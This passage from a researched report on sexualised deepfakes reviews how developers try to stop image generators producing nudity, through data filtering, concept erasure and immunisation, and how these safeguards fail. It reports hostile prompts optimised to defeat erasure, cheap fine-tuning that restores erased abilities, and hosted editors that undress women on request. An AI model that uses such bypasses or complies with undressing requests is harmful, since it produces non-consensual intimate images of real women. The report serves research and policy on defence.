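| 2.x, filtered | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Adult-tagged derivatives were about 200 times rarer for 2.x than for 1.x, but this overstates the effect of filtering because 2.x was unpopular overall. Its other derivatives were about 80 times rarer too. The ratio of adult-tagged to other derivatives (third column) accounts for this, and it fell much less, from 0.49 to 0.20. If 2.x had attracted as many other derivatives as 1.x and kept its own ratio, it would have had about 15,000 adult-tagged ones, roughly 60% fewer than 1.x.

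Filtering may also have caused some of version 2.x's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content" (NSFW, "not safe for work", means adult material). If everyone had left for that reason, the filter would account for the whole 200-fold difference. But another user complained that 2.0 was also poor at celebrities and artists, which a nudity filter doesn't obviously explain. Version 2.x also had a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, which may have made it worse at handling names. So the filter's effect on how people used 2.x probably lies between a 60% cut and a nearly total one, and these counts can't narrow that range.

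SDXL came out after 2.x but has about 100 times as many adult-tagged derivatives, which rules out the explanation that later versions simply had less time to collect them. SDXL could also show whether removing the filter reverses its effect, if Stability AI went back to unfiltered data, as Kamachee and colleagues think it did. But Stability AI didn't state in its SDXL report whether the training data contained adult images, and the main evidence that it did is what users made with the model. Using that evidence to prove that filtering works would be circular.

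Less adult use of one model also doesn't mean less abuse. The tag covers drawings and invented characters as well as real people, and anyone who found 2.x useless for nudity could go back to 1.x, as many seem to have done. A filtered 2.x is unlikely to have made much difference to the councillor while people could still download the unfiltered 1.x for free.

A developer's statement that it filtered its data is even weaker evidence. Alibaba devotes one sentence of its technical report on Wan 2.1, an open-weight video generator, to the subject, stating that it scored all its training data for adult content and filtered it. But Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan models made up 62% of the adult listings for ten leading open video generators on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of the other listings. Alibaba did not reply when they asked how the filtering worked.

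### What filtering does in a controlled test

Laboratory tests can separate the effect of filtering from users' tastes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studied a related safeguard that removes pictures of children from the training data, so that a model can't combine learned concepts of children and sex. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They trained pairs of models from scratch in the same way, one on a full dataset and the other on a filtered copy, and asked people to judge the results.

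The first difficulty was finding the pictures to remove. The best of more than 20 automatic methods caught 94% of the pictures of children, and it wrongly flagged 35% of the rest. In a collection of two billion images with children in 7% of them, missing 6% would leave

2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.06 ≈ 8.4 million

pictures of children in the training data. The filtered models were harder to misuse, but at most 12 prompts were enough to produce the stand-in image with high probability. Further training removed even that small advantage, and it could do so when the filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering of this kind gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. It also reduced what the models could do for everyone else. They became worse at playgrounds, for example, and less likely to draw a young woman when the prompt asked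 for a woman.

Fakes of adult women are harder to prevent in one respect, because a developer can't leave adult women out of a general image generator. It has to leave out the sexual material instead, which Creţu and colleagues consider harder to define and therefore to detect. They note that other researchers got sexually explicit images out of Stable Diffusion 2.x even though its training data had been filtered.

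The finding of "no protection" is compatible with the drop in adult use of 2.x because Creţu and colleagues measured what someone willing to retrain a model can do, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what a large number of users did. Anyone could have added adult content to 2.x, and the 186 adult-tagged derivatives show that a few people did, but most apparently preferred a model that needed no extra work. Filtering probably works better against casual abusers than determined ones, as long as the casual ones can't easily get an unfiltered model.

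### Teaching a finished model to avoid nudity

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to remove an ability from a finished one. This is called concept erasure. An influential early method, ESD, comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It builds on the guidance described earlier, in which the network guesses the noise once with the prompt and once without. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to give a different answer whenever the prompt contains the unwanted concept:

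new guess for (x, c, t) ← ε(x, t) − η [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is the noisy picture, t is the step in the process and c is the unwanted concept, such as "nudity". Every ε on the right-hand side is a guess by the frozen copy, and the first, ε(x, t), is its guess with no prompt. The expression in square brackets is the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the guess, which is the direction in which the word pushes the picture. The method subtracts this difference, so the edited model learns to move away from nudity when someone asks for it. The number η ("eta") sets how far it moves.

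Take a single value in the guess. Suppose the frozen copy guesses 0.30 with no prompt and 0.50 with "nudity". The difference is 0.20. With η at 1 the edited model should learn to answer

0.30 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.10

and with η at 3 it should answer −0.30. If η were 0, it would respond to "nudity" as if the user had typed nothing. In effect, ESD applies ordinary guidance with the opposite sign and makes the change permanent.

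In the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), ESD cut the share of images showing nudity in the nudity test from 51.5% to 22.2%, while one rival method left it almost unchanged at 51.4%. Erasure can also affect related subjects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes tests with everyday objects in which removing one concept affected related ones, or failed to remove a more specific version of it such as "red car". For nudity, the related subjects would include swimmers and classical sculpture.

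### What has improved since 2023

*Obliviate* (2026) applies the 2023 formula to autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece. In its tests, a higher η generally removed more of the concept but damaged other pictures, and the best setting differed between models.

ESD pushes a picture away from nudity without specifying what the model should draw instead. *VisualErase* (2026) describes giving the model an acceptable alternative by training it on 109 pairs of pictures, each with a nude picture and a clothed version that keeps the same person, pose and scene. *TEA* (2026) adjusts the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model than most of this research uses, to withstand prompts written to get round the erasure.

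Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including their own, SHACE. The table gives the failure rates of four of them on nudity. Software optimised the "hostile prompts" to defeat the erasure. The last two columns come from a second test, after the researchers trained each edited model further on a harmless subject, a particular dog.

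| Method | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts | Ordinary prompts, after harmless training | Hostile prompts, after harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (2023) | 44% | 76% | 50% | 91% |
| Co-Erasing (2025) | 2% | 12% | 30% | 77% |
| ResAlign (2025) | 12% | 38% | 14% | 38% |
| SHACE (2026) | 2% | 14% | 6% | 26% |

At release, the best recent methods failed on 2% of ordinary prompts, against 44% for ESD. These percentages don't measure how often a model drew a naked person, because the detector that Li, Xiong and colleagues used also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. *VisualErase* reports that the same detector often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, and uses a different judge for that reason. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, since all the methods were tested with the same detector, but it comes from the inventors of the method that did best.

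Erasure can also target a person. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing up to 100 celebrities from a model at once while preserving other concepts. This would help a woman whose face the model learned from its training data, but it would also stop the model from depicting her in satire and ordinary illustration. It would do little for a councillor, because the model has probably never learned her face.

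### When harmless training brings it back

People who download a model often train it further, to draw their own dog or copy a house style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can restore an erased concept by accident, even when the new pictures are unrelated to it. They called this concept resurgence, and the last two columns of the table show it. Co-Erasing was as good as any method at release, but after further training on pictures of a dog, its failure rate rose from 2% to 30% on ordinary prompts and from 12% to 77% on hostile ones.

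Erasure seems to hide an ability more often than it destroys it. Li, Xiong and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's attention heads, small components that control which parts of the prompt and picture influence each other. Some heads hardly change when people train a model on new subjects. If erasure has altered those heads, later training tends to pull them back towards their original state, which brings back the erased concept.

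SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and puts the erasure into the others. The researchers tested this by erasing the concept "gun" with and without the protection. At release, neither version failed on any ordinary prompts. After harmless training, the unprotected version failed on 34% and the protected version on 6%. This is progress against accidental recovery, though a 26% failure rate on hostile prompts for nudity is still high.

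### Resisting someone who means to undo it

Deliberate retraining is harder to withstand, because the person doing it can aim directly at the missing ability. Creţu and colleagues give a simple measure of the effort a misuser needs:

effort = t₁ + t₂ × Q

where t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, and Q the number of pictures needed before one is likely to succeed. A user of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so t₁ is zero and the operator tries to make Q very large. For an open-weight model, they argue, the developer should aim for altering it to take about as much effort as training a new one. Existing ways of altering a model take less than an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply. Only one person has to make that effort, since others can then download the result from a model-hosting site, unless the site screens for such files.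 Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, have shown that a site can do that for sexual adapters without generating any images.

Researchers have tried to raise t₁ with immunisation methods, which prepare a model to respond badly to harmful training. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports tests of up to 300 steps of such training (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The best-known result is from *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025), which Kamachee and colleagues cite as a method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on adult content while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures.

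GIFT alternates between training the model to predict noise correctly on safe pictures, which preserves its general skill, and training it to predict badly on unwanted ones. On the unwanted pictures, it also pushes the signals inside the network towards random noise. Abdalla and colleagues include this step because a model can predict badly while its inner layers still hold knowledge that later training can use.

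In a comparison of GIFT with ESD and an earlier immunisation method, IMMA, a model edited with ESD quickly regained the ability to produce explicit content. IMMA prevented this but damaged the model's ability to learn anything else. A model treated with GIFT produced noisy or failed pictures in response to explicit prompts but could still learn harmless subjects.

Abdalla and colleagues show sample pictures at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, but do not count how many explicit images got through at each point. The figure of 2,500 steps is therefore the last point they show, rather than a measured breaking point, and the protection may last longer. In their tests on painters' styles, GIFT blocked the style completely only until about step 600, after which the model began to reproduce its new training pictures. At the speeds that Creţu and colleagues report for two common kinds of training, 2,500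 steps would take only about eight minutes to an hour on one professional graphics card.

Abdalla and colleagues say that GIFT doesn't guarantee immunity and that more sophisticated techniques might defeat it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four other immunisation methods in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that the protection often failed when the later training differed even slightly from what the developer had prepared for. In many cases the immunised model relearned the blocked ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. Their image-generation tests concerned painting styles, so the result for nudity could differ. But they explain the failures by saying that each method had learned to resist one simulated attacker, and nothing in that explanation is specific to style.

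This weakness may be hard to remove, because the developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights. Anyone who downloads them then has unlimited time to try different ways around it, and needs only one to work.

Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that edit the weights, comes with no general guarantee against someone deliberately training the erased concept back in. *TEA* leaves such training outside its scope. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an open problem and notes a lack of defences against adapters in particular.

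The same paper mentions a more selective goal that researchers have hardly explored, which is to build a model that can learn either of two things alone but not both together. To protect women in public life, the two would be sexual content and a real person's likeness. A novelist could then still adapt a model to erotic drawings, and a family could adapt one to its holiday portraits. This would still leave gaps, because a user may not need to teach the model both. Generators that accept uploaded photographs can already take the likeness from the photograph, so only the sexual content is left to block.

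Most of these experiments used 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from text. They provide little evidence of how well the training that Black Forest Labs reports for FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits uploaded photographs, would hold up.

### Protecting the photograph instead

If developers can't secure the model, it may be possible to protect the councillor's portrait instead. An image file stores the colour of each pixel as numbers between 0 and 255. A protection tool changes those numbers so slightly, by no more than about 2 in one recent experiment, that a person sees the same face. The tool chooses changes meant to interfere with how a generator processes the picture, so editing the portrait, or training a likeness model on it, should produce garbled images.

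Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) point out in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* that these tools assume the generator won't change. Someone who cleans up the picture or adapts the model can weaken the protection. The tools also leave the work to the person depicted. A council could treat its official portraits before publishing them, but others own the newspaper photographs and the recordings of council meetings, and untreated portraits from past years are already online.

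In October 2026, Kang and colleagues proposed that developers of open-weight models train them to prevent misuse of protected pictures. The models should treat unprotected pictures as before and work with the protection tools people already use, so that nobody has to republish old photographs. This protective behaviour should also survive attempts to remove it from the weights.

Their experiment focused on the last of these. They retrained the part of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that converts pictures into compact numbers and back, so that a protected picture turned into a harsh, high-contrast pattern. They edited protected and unprotected copies of the same picture and scored how different the results looked. The score was 0.225 with the original model, which reflects the protection tool alone, and about 0.75 with the retrained ones. Then, as an attacker might, they trained the protective behaviour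 away.

| Version | Score before the attack | Score after the attack | Passes through the attacker's data until protection was gone | Fidelity to unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to respect protection | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| Also trained against short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| Also trained against long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 | 25.7 dB |

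Only the long rehearsals made the protection last, and ordinary users paid for it. Fidelity here means how accurately the model reproduces a picture that nobody has protected, on a logarithmic scale. The drop from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels (dB) means that the average squared error grew by a factor of

10^((30.9 − 25.7) / 10) ≈ 3.3

The test used 100 paintings, all treated with a single protection tool, so it isn't known how well the method works on faces. A second run ended with a score of 0.495 instead of 0.622. Kang and colleagues describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", and warn that people who trust an exaggerated guarantee are worse off than those who know the protection is fragile.

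The proposal also assumes that an attacker can't get the model's original, unprotected weights. That could be true of a future model released only in protected form. It isn't true of Stable Diffusion, the test case, so models already in circulation can't gain this protection. Even with new models, the councillor would have to treat each photograph, and the protection would work only if the developer of the generator her abuser chose had taken part.

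### What developers say they have done

Developers of open-weight models therefore have several measures that would make abuse harder, though none would prevent it. Kamachee and colleagues checked whether developers report using these measures in the ten most downloaded families of open-weight video generators in October 2025. They read the technical reports and licences and wrote to all ten developers. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, and their reply was brief.

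| Measure | Developers that report it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering adult content out of the training data | 2 (one only by email) |
| Erasure, safety retraining or protection against tampering | 0 |
| Testing whether the model can produce adult content | 2 (one only by email) |
| Testing the same after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 |

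A developer that reports no measure may still have taken one. Kamachee and colleagues read only reports available in English, and several of the developers work mainly in other languages. But people outside a company can't judge whether a measure works if the company doesn't describe it. The counts also concern video generators, and the results for still-image generators may differ.

Licence terms are the most common measure and the weakest. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibits NCII in two sections, yet the model accounted for 46% of the search results for these ten generators on the adult Reddit forums that Kamachee and colleagues checked, compared with 24% on general ones. Cosmos, the only model whose report describes tests for sexual content in any detail, made up 6% of results on the general forums and less than 0.1% on the adult ones. That is encouraging, but Nvidia built Cosmos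 to simulate physical environments for machines such as robots, so people looking for sexual videos had little reason to choose it.

The lack of a test after fine-tuning matters most, because altered versions of open-weight models are a major source of the abuse. Testing only the released model shows how it behaves when nobody alters it. To show how easily the ability can be restored, the developer would have to train the model on adult content itself, as an abuser might, and publish how much work that took. Some developers of other open-weight models already run tests of this kind. The alteration needs so little computing that cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for a company that has just paid to train a video generator.

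Releasing a model in stages would give its developer another chance to find problems. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service for some months, watch what people try to make with it, and correct what it can before giving up control of the weights. Kamachee and colleagues note that this is more of a burden for small developers and universities than for large companies, but several of the ten models come from companies that could afford it.

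## What do model-hosting sites and nudifier apps add?

People can make sexualised deepfakes without altering a model themselves, because model-hosting sites and nudifier apps offer tools that others have made. Before the hosting site Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, its users had shared tens of thousands of them, nearly all of women. In the summer of 2026, seven of the nine leading image-editing models on the larger site Hugging Face undressed the woman in a test picture when researchers asked them to in plain words.

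### From a file of weights to an upload box

Model weights alone are of little use to a man with a grudge against a councillor. He would also need a suitable computer, software to run the model and some idea of how to use it. Other people remove these obstacles. A hobbyist trains an adapter and uploads it, and a hosting site lists it beside sample pictures. Someone else then builds the model into a web page with an upload box, or into an app that charges for each picture.

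Civitai opened in late 2022, a few months after the release of Stable Diffusion. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes its new features as an easy web interface with large previews of what each model could make, and the ratings, likes and comments of a social network. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that users can also post paid requests, called bounties, for particular kinds of AI-generated media.

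Hugging Face is a library for AI of all kinds. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) report in *Unmoderated by Design* that it had more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces" in July 2026. A Space is a small web page where anyone can try a model, usually for free, without installing anything or knowing what model weights are.

### Whose likenesses did people share?

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders tagged "Celebrity", a tag used almost entirely for realistic likenesses of identifiable people. Users downloaded them about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used the site's own "person of interest" label instead and found 33,804 likeness adapters, 15% of all adapters on the site. The two counts cover nearly the same period, so they largely describe the same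 files. Their agreement suggests that neither label was badly inaccurate.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 2,083 likeness models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. Of these, 2,008 (96%) depicted women, 74 depicted men and one depicted a non-binary person, a ratio of 27 women for every man. Women are also over-represented among the images posted on Civitai in general, but much less so. In a sample of about 40,000 images, many of them showing invented characters, Wagner and Cetinic found about six women for every man.

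It is harder to say how many of the models were for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and fewer than 0.5% "nude" or "nsfw". They had reason to avoid explicit labels, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people while allowing models that could make them. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not check what the models produced. Other content on Civitai suggests that sexual use may have been more common than the tags indicate. By December 2024 about 80% of the images posted there carried some kind of adult rating, up from 41% two years earlier, and one of the site's 30 most downloaded adapters was for making clothed people appear naked.

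Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive for uploaders. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Wagner and Cetinic point to a leaderboard on the site that ranked people who made celebrity models, so some were probably competing for status. A small number of the 2,804 uploaders were extremely active, including one who shared 975 models, but half shared only one.

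Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the people depicted by the adapters and arrived at 8,243 individuals. Actors, rather than politicians or journalists, were the most common targets among both men and women. The second most common group was public figures among the men and adult performers among the women. The 100 most downloaded models depicted actors, musicians, adult performers and internet personalities, apart from two that covered groups.

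That method can't identify people without much of a public record, so it would miss most local councillors. Being little known didn't protect women either, since one with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. But someone who wants a fake of a councillor hardly needs a likeness model now that an editing model can work from her portrait.

### What did Civitai's ban achieve?

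In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people. Payment processors had put pressure on the company, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai's announcement presented the ban mainly as a matter of complying with regulations. It deleted at least 50,000 models. That is more than either research team had counted, but uploads were still rising. At the December 2024 rate of almost 2,400 a month, five more months would have added

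34,439 + 5 × 2,400 ≈ 46,400

and some likeness models had never had the "Celebrity" tag.

Civitai gave uploaders short notice, and users saved copies of the models before it ran out. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, mostly under names that did not show what the models were. This made the models harder for casual users to find, but a woman who searched Hugging Face for her own name would also not have learned that there was a model of her.

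Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly banned models for generating real people's likenesses. The company relied on others to report violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when the publication sent Hugging Face a list of models made for sexual images of celebrities, the company removed only some of them. It did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material, though that would have been an obvious place to start.

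The re-uploaded models that 404 Media traced were about a tenth of those deleted, so the true share may be higher. The ban removed most of the collection from the best-known site offering it, but did not affect copies that people already had. Nobody has measured whether fewer sexualised deepfakes followed, and any fall would be hard to attribute to the ban because new editing models spread in the same months.

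### The audit of Hugging Face

AI Forensics ran three tests on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. For one of them, on 25 June, Bouchaud and Semenzin's team collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. About 3% of these checked the finished picture for explicit content, usually with the simple Stable Diffusion safety checker, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph.

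Reading code can miss a safeguard that sits elsewhere, such as in the model's weights. The researchers therefore tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest, asking each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture with one short request and no tricks. Seven complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request. Nine models can't represent the whole site, but visitors looking for an image editor are likely to see these first.

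For the third test, the team published its own image-editing Spaces and logged what people asked for. The Spaces did not mention adult content, and every request returned an error message instead of an image. In a week, the team collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The numbers in the table are calculated from the percentages Bouchaud and Semenzin give.

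| Requests | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,081 | 100% |
| Sexual | 789 | 73% |
| Sexual, and altering a person in the uploaded picture | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual, and targeting a minor | 53 | 5% |
| Showing a recognisable person, for any purpose | 39 | 3.6% |

Women made up 95% of the people users tried to sexualise. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because their Spaces were not advertised for sexual use. That inference is fair for Spaces with an adult label, but it may not hold for image editors in general. People whom ChatGPT has refused must look elsewhere, while people who want a background removed don't need to, so a little-known editor may attract an unusually large share of abusers.

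The error messages may also have inflated the count. A user who got one might have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would have counted separately. To protect privacy, the team did not record users' accounts, so the 1,081 submissions could have come from a thousand people or a hundred.

The last row matters most for women in public life. Even if all 39 requests with a recognisable person were attempts to sexualise a woman, they would be only about 6% of the 622. As with Grok, the figure leaves out anyone software can't recognise. Bouchaud and Semenzin also could not tell how many of the unknown people were real rather than AI-generated.

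### Can a hosting site check what it hosts?

The audit appeared on 28 July, and two days later the US senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites WIRED's account of the company's response. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors adopt and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August whether it had ever tried, how many tools it had removed, and how a woman could report one that had been used against her. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the media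 regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

The company's objection has some force. Each Space is a separate program, and one filter for all of them would have to work inside more than a million programs that Hugging Face didn't write. But the site could test what a Space does by using it as a visitor would, without touching its code. In a 5 August update to the web page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. The group has already run it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that can. The update doesn't include error rates, which the company would need before it removed anything automatically. The site would also have to repeat the test whenever an author changed the code.

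Hugging Face can act on the results because Spaces run on its own service, so it can switch one off at any time. In running Spaces, it is more like the operator of a hosted model than a library.

Downloadable models need a different kind of check, and their descriptions are a poor guide to their safety. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face with three established ways of provoking unsafe images. They found that the usual measure, which counts every image a detector flags, greatly overstates the danger, because many flagged images are garbled or don't show what the prompt asked for. On a stricter measure, many of the altered models kept some of their safety even without added safeguards. Others were highly unsafe, including some that looked harmless before testing.

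These results are more reassuring than AI Forensics', but the tests differed. Han and colleagues measured how well text-to-image models resist attack. AI Forensics asked image-editing models to undress someone in a picture, and most complied.

Testing models by generating images is also too slow for a site that receives huge numbers of uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that Civitai's users train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a month. Their alternative is to feed random noise into a model with the adapter attached and record the signals inside the network, without ever turning them into a picture. If Δ is the adapter and ν₁ to νₘ are m different samples of noise, the adapter's "fingerprint" is

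Φ(Δ) = (1/m) · [H(Δ, ν₁) + H(Δ, ν₂) + … + H(Δ, νₘ)]

where H is the network's internal response to one sample, averaged over the steps of the diffusion process. They used 1,024 samples for each adapter. They then trained a simple classifier on the fingerprints of 1,000 adapters made from ordinary pictures and 1,000 made from pornography. It also worked on adapters whose training pictures came from collections it had not seen, which suggests that it had learned to detect sexual content and not the quirks of a particular collection.

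The method detects adapters trained directly on sexual material, but not harmful abilities that arise from combining several adapters. It would probably also miss a likeness model trained on a minister's press photographs, because nothing in those pictures is sexual. A site that wants to keep out likeness models needs a rule about them, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence that the person depicted has consented.

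Whether Hugging Face is willing to enforce its rules is a separate question. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others with their safeguards stripped out remained. Those are a different kind of model, but the pattern resembles the company's response to Transformer. Stokel-Walker notes that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the question more pressing.

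### The business of nudifier apps

A nudifier app removes the remaining effort of making a deepfake. Ding and colleagues describe these apps as a fast-growing economy worth millions of dollars. An app's owner can use an open-weight model that someone else paid a great deal to train, and each picture takes only seconds of computing, so the main expense is probably finding customers. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research firm Graphika, which counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023, an average of about 700,000 each.

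The gateway pages in the audits of politicians link a woman's portrait to a nudifier app. People who search for her find the page, so her name advertises the app for free. Removing a page doesn't shut down the app, and if the app closes, the page's owner can link to a different one.

The apps depend on other companies, and Civitai's ban shows how much influence payment processors can have over a business that has long ignored its critics.

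App stores are less effective when they judge apps by their descriptions. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that openly offer to undress people. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) studied apps that present themselves as harmless fun, such as putting a friend's face into a film scene. They found 420 in the two stores, of which 155 worked and let users combine two pictures of their choice. They tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body in each app, using AI-generated test pictures.

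| Store | Apps tested | No technical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 85 | 80% |
| Google | 70 | 59% |
| Both | 155 | 70% |

None of the apps described itself as a nudifier. A store that looked only for that word, or a law that defined the banned product by its advertising, would have allowed them all. Stan makes a similar point about the European Union's ban on nudifier apps, since the tools on Hugging Face needn't be apps. Daffalla and colleagues conclude that stores and lawmakers should require safety filters in any app with this ability, whatever its stated purpose. The 46 or so apps that did block the nude pictures show that this is practical.

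### Are new safeguards pointless while unsafe models exist?

Anyone can still download Stable Diffusion 1.5 and thousands of adapters for it, so if a new model refuses to undress a councillor, her abuser can use the old one. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that a developer who spends money on safeguards therefore makes the product worse for honest users and protects nobody.

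The disagreement comes down to how many people switch. If a safeguard turns away N people who want to make a fake, and a share s of them use another tool instead, then

people stopped = N × (1 − s)

The argument needs s to be close to 1, which is probably true for determined abusers. When Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.x, many users stayed with the earlier version, and Civitai's users saved thousands of likeness models within weeks.

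Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles deter many less determined people. They give the example of online piracy, where films remain available to anyone who looks hard enough, yet one study they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. They add that a substantial share of the people who make sexualised deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill.

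Piracy is an imperfect comparison because a viewer who can't find a free copy can buy the film, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a councillor has no lawful version and may keep searching. Grok provides better evidence, and it shows that convenience creates abuse as well as relocating it. Nudifier apps and unsafe models were easy to find throughout 2025, but Grok still far outpaced the leading specialist sites once X let people alter a photograph by replying to it. If everyone who wanted such images had already been making them elsewhere, the new feature would have moved the abuse without adding so much to it. The episode doesn't give a value for s, because many of Grok's images were milder than what nudifier apps make and some users were joining in a public craze.

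Old models also lose their appeal as better ones appear. Hawkins and colleagues saw this after Black Forest Labs released its open-weight model Flux in August 2024. Uploads of likeness models to Civitai jumped that month, and by December 44% of the new Flux adapters there were likeness models. In the sample they examined closely, likeness models for Flux had about 722,000 downloads in roughly five months, against 759,000 for Stable Diffusion in about 25. Per month, that is

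(722,000 / 5) / (759,000 / 25) ≈ 4.8

times as many. The ratio flatters Flux a little, because Civitai was small when it started. Still, if abusers had been content with the old models, they would have had no reason to move so quickly. A safeguard in a new model therefore denies them an improvement they want, even if it takes nothing away from them.

The ageing of models offers only limited protection, too. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face over two years after its release. The gain from each new generation of models will also shrink once fakes are convincing and take seconds to make, and a fake doesn't have to be convincing to humiliate the woman in it. Most important, abusers can choose the best unsafe model available. A careful developer achieves little if a competitor releases an equally good model without safeguards in the same month,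 and the AI Forensics audit suggests that this had happened with image editors by mid-2026. Old models would become out of date only if safeguards were common among the leading developers of open-weight models.

### What would be lost without open weights

None of this is an argument against publishing weights in general. Kamachee and colleagues, who strongly criticise careless releases, argue that open-weight models spread power that a few companies would otherwise hold, and let outsiders study safety. Research on removing sexual content from a model's weights depends on open releases, since nobody outside OpenAI could have run those experiments on DALL·E 2. Open models also let adults make erotic images of consenting or fictional people, which most hosted services refuse to generate.

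Of the 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, about 84% had no name or description pointing to a real person and no name pointing to sexual content. Some uploaders hide what their models are for, so the true share of harmless models is lower, but most people were apparently adapting these generators for purposes other than abuse. Even models made to depict real people have defensible uses. Two of those that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and a satirist might want one.

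Hosting sites can let people publish model weights without running every model in the browser for anyone who visits. A researcher or an illustrator can download a model, so blocking an unfiltered undressing tool on the site mainly affects people who can't or won't install one themselves. In the AI Forensics experiment, more than half of the requests were attempts to sexualise a woman in a picture. Requiring filters on public image-editing demos would therefore hinder open research very little, while making misuse harder for the people most likely to be deterred.

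## What must makers now do by law?

Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to offer an AI system that is built to make sexualised deepfakes, or one that makes them easily and lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban is much easier to apply to nudifier apps and hosted chatbots than to open-weight models, and it doesn't cover most bikini edits of the kind Grok made.

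The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Members of the European Parliament started the campaign for it, according to Köver's *Nudifier-Verbot* (2026). It passed as part of a package that mostly simplifies or delays other duties in the Act. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The abstentions are poor evidence of doubts about the ban, because members had to vote on the whole package at once.

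### Built for abuse, or easily used for it

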